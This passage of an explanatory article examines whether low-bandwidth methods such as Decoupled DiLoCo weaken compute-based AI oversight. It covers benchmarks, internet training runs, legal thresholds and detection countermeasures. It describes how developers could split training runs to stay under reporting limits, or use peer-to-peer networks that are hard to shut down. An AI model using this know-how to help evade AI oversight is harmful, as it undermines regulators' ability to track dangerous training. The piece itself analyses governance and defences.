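so it depends on both the amount of text and the batch size. Suppose one replica takes eight steps of a million tokens each. A second that manages only four such steps gets half the weight. A third that loses half its chips, and takes eight steps of half a million tokens, has processed as much text as the second but gets only a quarter of the weight of the first.

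The team tested the grace window by training a two-billion-parameter model on eight replicas that used two generations of Google's chips. The slowest replicas ran 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added further random variation. When the synchronizer waited for all eight replicas, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 percent on text benchmarks and 37.6 percent on image benchmarks. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the chips were always busy, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding the short wait of the grace window kept the chips busy and brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0.

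With eight replicas, models of two, five and nine billion parameters performed about as well as models trained with data parallelism, and so did two mixture-of-experts models. However, Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their own variant of DiLoCo produced worse models than data parallelism, a result the team acknowledges.

The hardware failure figures come from a simulation that assumes each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

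| Simulated method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, cannot resize after a failure | 72% | 27% |
| Data parallelism, continues without the failed chips | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 88% |

Google DeepMind's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88 percent with 27 percent. The comparison with 58 percent is fairer, because Google already has a way to continue a data-parallel run without the failed chips. At 150,000 chips, the advantage over that method is only ten percentage points. The announcement also reports a bandwidth of 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers, compared with 198 for data parallelism, but this result is also simulated.

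But Google has also trained a model over actual slow links. According to Douillard, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The baseline was presumably data parallelism over similar links, where the chips would spend most of their time waiting, so the run was not necessarily faster than one in a single data center. The result still supports the 2025 simulation, in which a model of about this size needed between one and two gigabits per second.

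Douillard also reports average benchmark scores from real training of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for data parallelism. These scores appear to be for the paper's five-billion-parameter models, whose results average to almost the same numbers. The announcement doesn't include a score for the model trained across four regions.

Because replicas can join and leave during training, a developer can also add spare chips for part of a run. The Decoupled DiLoCo team tried this with a two-billion-parameter model, adding up to 12 temporary replicas to four permanent ones while keeping the total computation fixed. With all 12, training took 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for data parallelism. With one temporary replica, Decoupled DiLoCo saved 10 percent of the training time, while data parallelism became 7 percent slower because it has to copy the model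 to the new site and then exchange gradients with that site at every step.

### Training outside Google

Other groups had trained models over the internet before Google reported doing so. *OpenDiLoCo* reported training models of up to 1.1 billion parameters in 2024, and Prime Intellect trained the ten-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 later that year. In its announcement, *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the company called this a tenfold increase over its earlier research and named frontier-size models as the next goal.

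Covenant-72B, from 2026, is about seven times larger again. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lists it among the variants of DiLoCo. Its developers, some of whom had also worked on SparseLoCo, trained its 72 billion parameters over the internet with "trustless peers", meaning participants who do not have to trust one another. This shows that a model of that size can be trained over slow links, but measuring how much quality is lost requires a data-parallel run of the same model on the same text. The largest such comparison in Google's papers is by Charles and colleagues, at ten billion parameters.

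## Does low-bandwidth training weaken oversight of large clusters?

The effect on oversight depends partly on whether one developer runs all the sites (distributed training) or many parties contribute chips (decentralized training). Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to help the leading AI companies most, and regulators already know these companies. Decentralized training may include contributors unknown to regulators. Its supporters want to build open models that rival those of the large companies, and startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

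Kryś and colleagues have four concerns about these methods. A developer could split a training run into smaller jobs that each stay under a reporting limit. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. Advanced capabilities could also spread to many more people, training could become harder to detect, and authorities could find it hard to shut a run down. Shutting one down would be hardest in a peer-to-peer network, where the computers coordinate directly with one another and there is no central server to switch off. If some computers drop out, the rest reorganize and carry on. No training network was fully decentralized in mid-2025, but some startups were aiming for it.

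They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall, but they also see benefits. It could keep a few companies from controlling AI. It could also train on private data that the owners would not give to an AI company, such as recordings from cars, because the data can stay where they are. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models remain far behind the best ones and society's defenses improve.

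They also think that export controls on chips keep their value. Low-bandwidth methods change where the chips can be, but a training run still needs as many chips, and the leading companies can adopt any new method themselves. They suggest extending the controls to memory speed and to the equipment that links chips within a server, which matter as much with DiLoCo as without it.

Others draw a stronger conclusion, that oversight based on large clusters will fail. The argument has four premises:

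1. Training a frontier model takes large clusters of chips.
2. Authorities can find and count large clusters.
3. Low-bandwidth methods remove the need to put the chips in one place.
4. They do so at frontier scale and at a bearable cost.

If all this is true, a developer could train a frontier model on clusters too small for authorities to notice.

### How much computation a dangerous model needs

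Oversight of large clusters is meant to catch dangerous models. Today's most capable models come from such clusters, but dangerous ones may not always need so much computation. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds are therefore a poor basis for lasting regulation. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more small developers, and governments have to raise it. Meanwhile, developers learn to do more with the same computation, so models below the new threshold become as capable as the ones that originally worried lawmakers. Ball's example was GPT-4, which by his figure had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with eight billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Letting models reason for longer before answering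 adds to the problem, because it can make them more capable without more training.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to frontier AI development. Even at the lowest of these rates, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 FLOP in four years.

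This would weaken cluster-based oversight even without DiLoCo, because it means a decentralized network can become dangerous without ever catching up with the frontier. Such oversight is still useful, since the largest runs usually reach a new capability first, which gives governments some warning.

### Finding clusters and knowing what they do

Outsiders can find large data centers. The research firm SemiAnalysis said in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that in 2024 it had quarterly power data, including forecasts, for more than 5,000 of them. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in March 2025 that only around a dozen companies had enough computing power for frontier models, even counting all of each company's sites together.

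Chips that nobody has located are harder to deal with. Smuggled chips lack the sales records that investigators would normally follow, and Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Even if authorities can account for most of the world's AI chips, the rest may be numerous enough for a large training run.

Authorities also know much less about what the chips are doing than about where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures from developers, and that none has set up an independent technical check. In one set of tests, software recognized AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but the tests assumed a cooperative cloud provider. Nobody has systematically measured how well such software works against deliberate evasion.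 Its accuracy also drops when a run is split across several providers, so low-bandwidth training, which makes such splitting easier, worsens an existing weakness.

### What remains visible when the chips are spread out

Several sites can replace one huge site and still be easy to find. Epoch AI's 23-site design would draw ten gigawatts and run about 3.7 million chips. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Even the smallest would hold about 110,000 chips and draw more power than OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was drawing at the time of Epoch AI's comparison.

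A 2023 US executive order would have covered every one of these sites. It required reports on clusters that had fast networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. By Epoch AI's figures, the smallest site would have about six times that computing power. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Splitting a run across sites adds network links that can fail and requires permits from several states. It also commits the developer to methods that need little communication, though the next advance might need more. Companies would turn to many sites mainly for runs of around ten gigawatts or more, with hundreds of megawatts or even gigawatts at each site.

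Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about oversight were overstated, for similar reasons. A government could track a company's chip purchases wherever the company installed the chips. Cloud providers record how much computing power their customers rent, and could share these records to catch someone who splits a training run between providers. Large data centers are hard to build in secret, and a developer that used many small ones would have to connect them with so much optical fiber that the construction would be easy to spot.

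Streaming DiLoCo weakens the point about fiber most. Epoch AI's design needs six petabits per second between neighboring sites because it exchanges full gradients at every step. With four-bit updates and 100 steps between synchronizations, each replica of the same 72-trillion-parameter model would have to send 288 terabits every 500 seconds, an average of about 0.6 terabits per second. Combining updates from 23 sites could multiply this several times, but it would still take only around a thousandth of the original capacity. No one has tested DiLoCo near this size. Still, authorities should not count on finding a future multi-site run by its cables. Its chips and power supply are better clues, because low-bandwidth training doesn't reduce the need for either.

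Transformer added a caveat about reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. This needs fewer exchanges between chips than ordinary training on text, so developers may not need large sites or new cables for it. Epoch AI describes how Prime Intellect used it over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed attempts, and making the attempts took four times as much computing power as updating the model. In reinforcement learning, the machines making the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they do not have to wait for each update.

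Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, although the cause may have been the reinforcement learning rather than the distributed hardware. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

### How far internet training is from the frontier

Large companies can afford to train across several sites even without DiLoCo, but they are visible to authorities. The argument against cluster-based oversight holds only if some developer is both hard to detect and able to train frontier models. Networks that train over the internet are the most likely to be hard to detect.

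According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs conducted over the internet as of December 2025 had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. However, internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

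Epoch AI is optimistic about the bandwidth problem but doubts that decentralized networks can gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on computers lent by the public. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion worth of equipment and infrastructure, which is enough money to build a gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

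The Folding@home figure is probably too high for language model training, which puts different demands on computers than simulating proteins does, as Kryś and colleagues caution. The Bitcoin figure shows how much money a decentralized network can attract, but Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and a training network would need a comparable way to reward its contributors.

Adding replicas also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from Google's scaling results that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If that trend held, training across 10,000 participants would take six times as much computation as a centralized run, but this figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond eight replicas. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 404*, thought that the same Google results had significant implications for AI policy but still had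 to be proved at larger scale.

### What the law covers and what authorities can detect

Legal compute thresholds matter as well as the gap to the frontier. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Unless the developer can rebut this presumption, it must follow additional rules for systemic risk, such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents.

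These rules have applied since August 2025. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act. The amendment postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, added prohibited uses and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The threshold is still 10^25 in a copy of *Article 51* from August 2026, which allows the Commission to change the figure as technology develops.

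California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher and applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Neither threshold depends on where the computation takes place. If a developer trains a model at five sites, each performing 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

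Low-bandwidth training can, however, help a developer avoid rules that apply to each facility or customer separately. Ball's main example was a proposal to make data centers verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to train a large model. A customer could stay below that threshold at each data center by splitting the work among several. The revoked US rule on clusters had the same weakness because it applied to each cluster, not to the whole training run.

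Laws based on total computation depend on someone reporting the total. A large company has employees, investors and customers who might notice if it lied. In a peer-to-peer network, it may be unclear who the developer is, and therefore who must add up the contributions or answer for the model. Kryś and colleagues describe such a network as having no obvious point of accountability.

This may become a practical question well before internet training reaches the frontier. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, performed about 9 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it would take about 129 days to reach the EU's threshold for additional rules and three and a half years to reach California's threshold. Grok 4 used about 50 times the EU threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates.

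California's legislature anticipated part of this problem when it found, in SB 53, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation (text reproduced in ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Countermeasures

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study, Rahman (2026) concludes that developers may be able to use distributed training to avoid oversight of large clusters, so regulators have to design rules to detect and prevent this. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and cluster registration thresholds that count memory as well as computing power.

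Chip tracking is useful because it works even when the chips are in different places. Authorities could register who owns the chips and check where they are. Barnett proposes that new chips should work only if their location is verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registers and software-based location checks as achievable in the near term. Chips that securely count their own operations are further off, needing 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. None of these measures would immediately account for chips already sold without records.

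Whistleblowers can reveal what an outside inspector would miss, such as several sites working on the same model. SB 53 already protects people who tell their employer or regulators about violations or catastrophic risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Whistleblowing is more likely to help with a company that has many employees than with a network of anonymous volunteers.

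Forensic accounting means looking for a hidden project through its financial records. Spreading chips across many sites does not reduce the total cost of the chips and electricity. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a related system in which AI companies would log all their chip use in hours and the purpose of each job. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that further auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Their proposal could work for a company with many sites, but it assumes that authorities already know which company to audit.

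Cloud providers could also compare their records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that authorities could probably detect split-up training if the few large providers identified their customers and reported large jobs. They see the main obstacle as political, because providers in the United States, Europe and China would have to cooperate. Their approach does not cover chips that a developer owns and runs privately.

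Each DiLoCo replica needs enough memory for the whole model, so a threshold based on memory would limit the size of model that a small unregistered cluster could train. It would be less effective against methods that split the model across many machines. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research has trained a model with eight billion parameters that way.

If a memory limit is not enough, Barnett suggests requiring smaller clusters to register, which would mean more intrusive monitoring. Barnett would also restrict research on distributed training as part of an international agreement to halt AI development. That might slow further progress, but Google and several startups have already published their methods. Lower registration thresholds would also affect more people who have no interest in training a dangerous model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that thresholds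 low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt a great deal of ordinary academic and business work.
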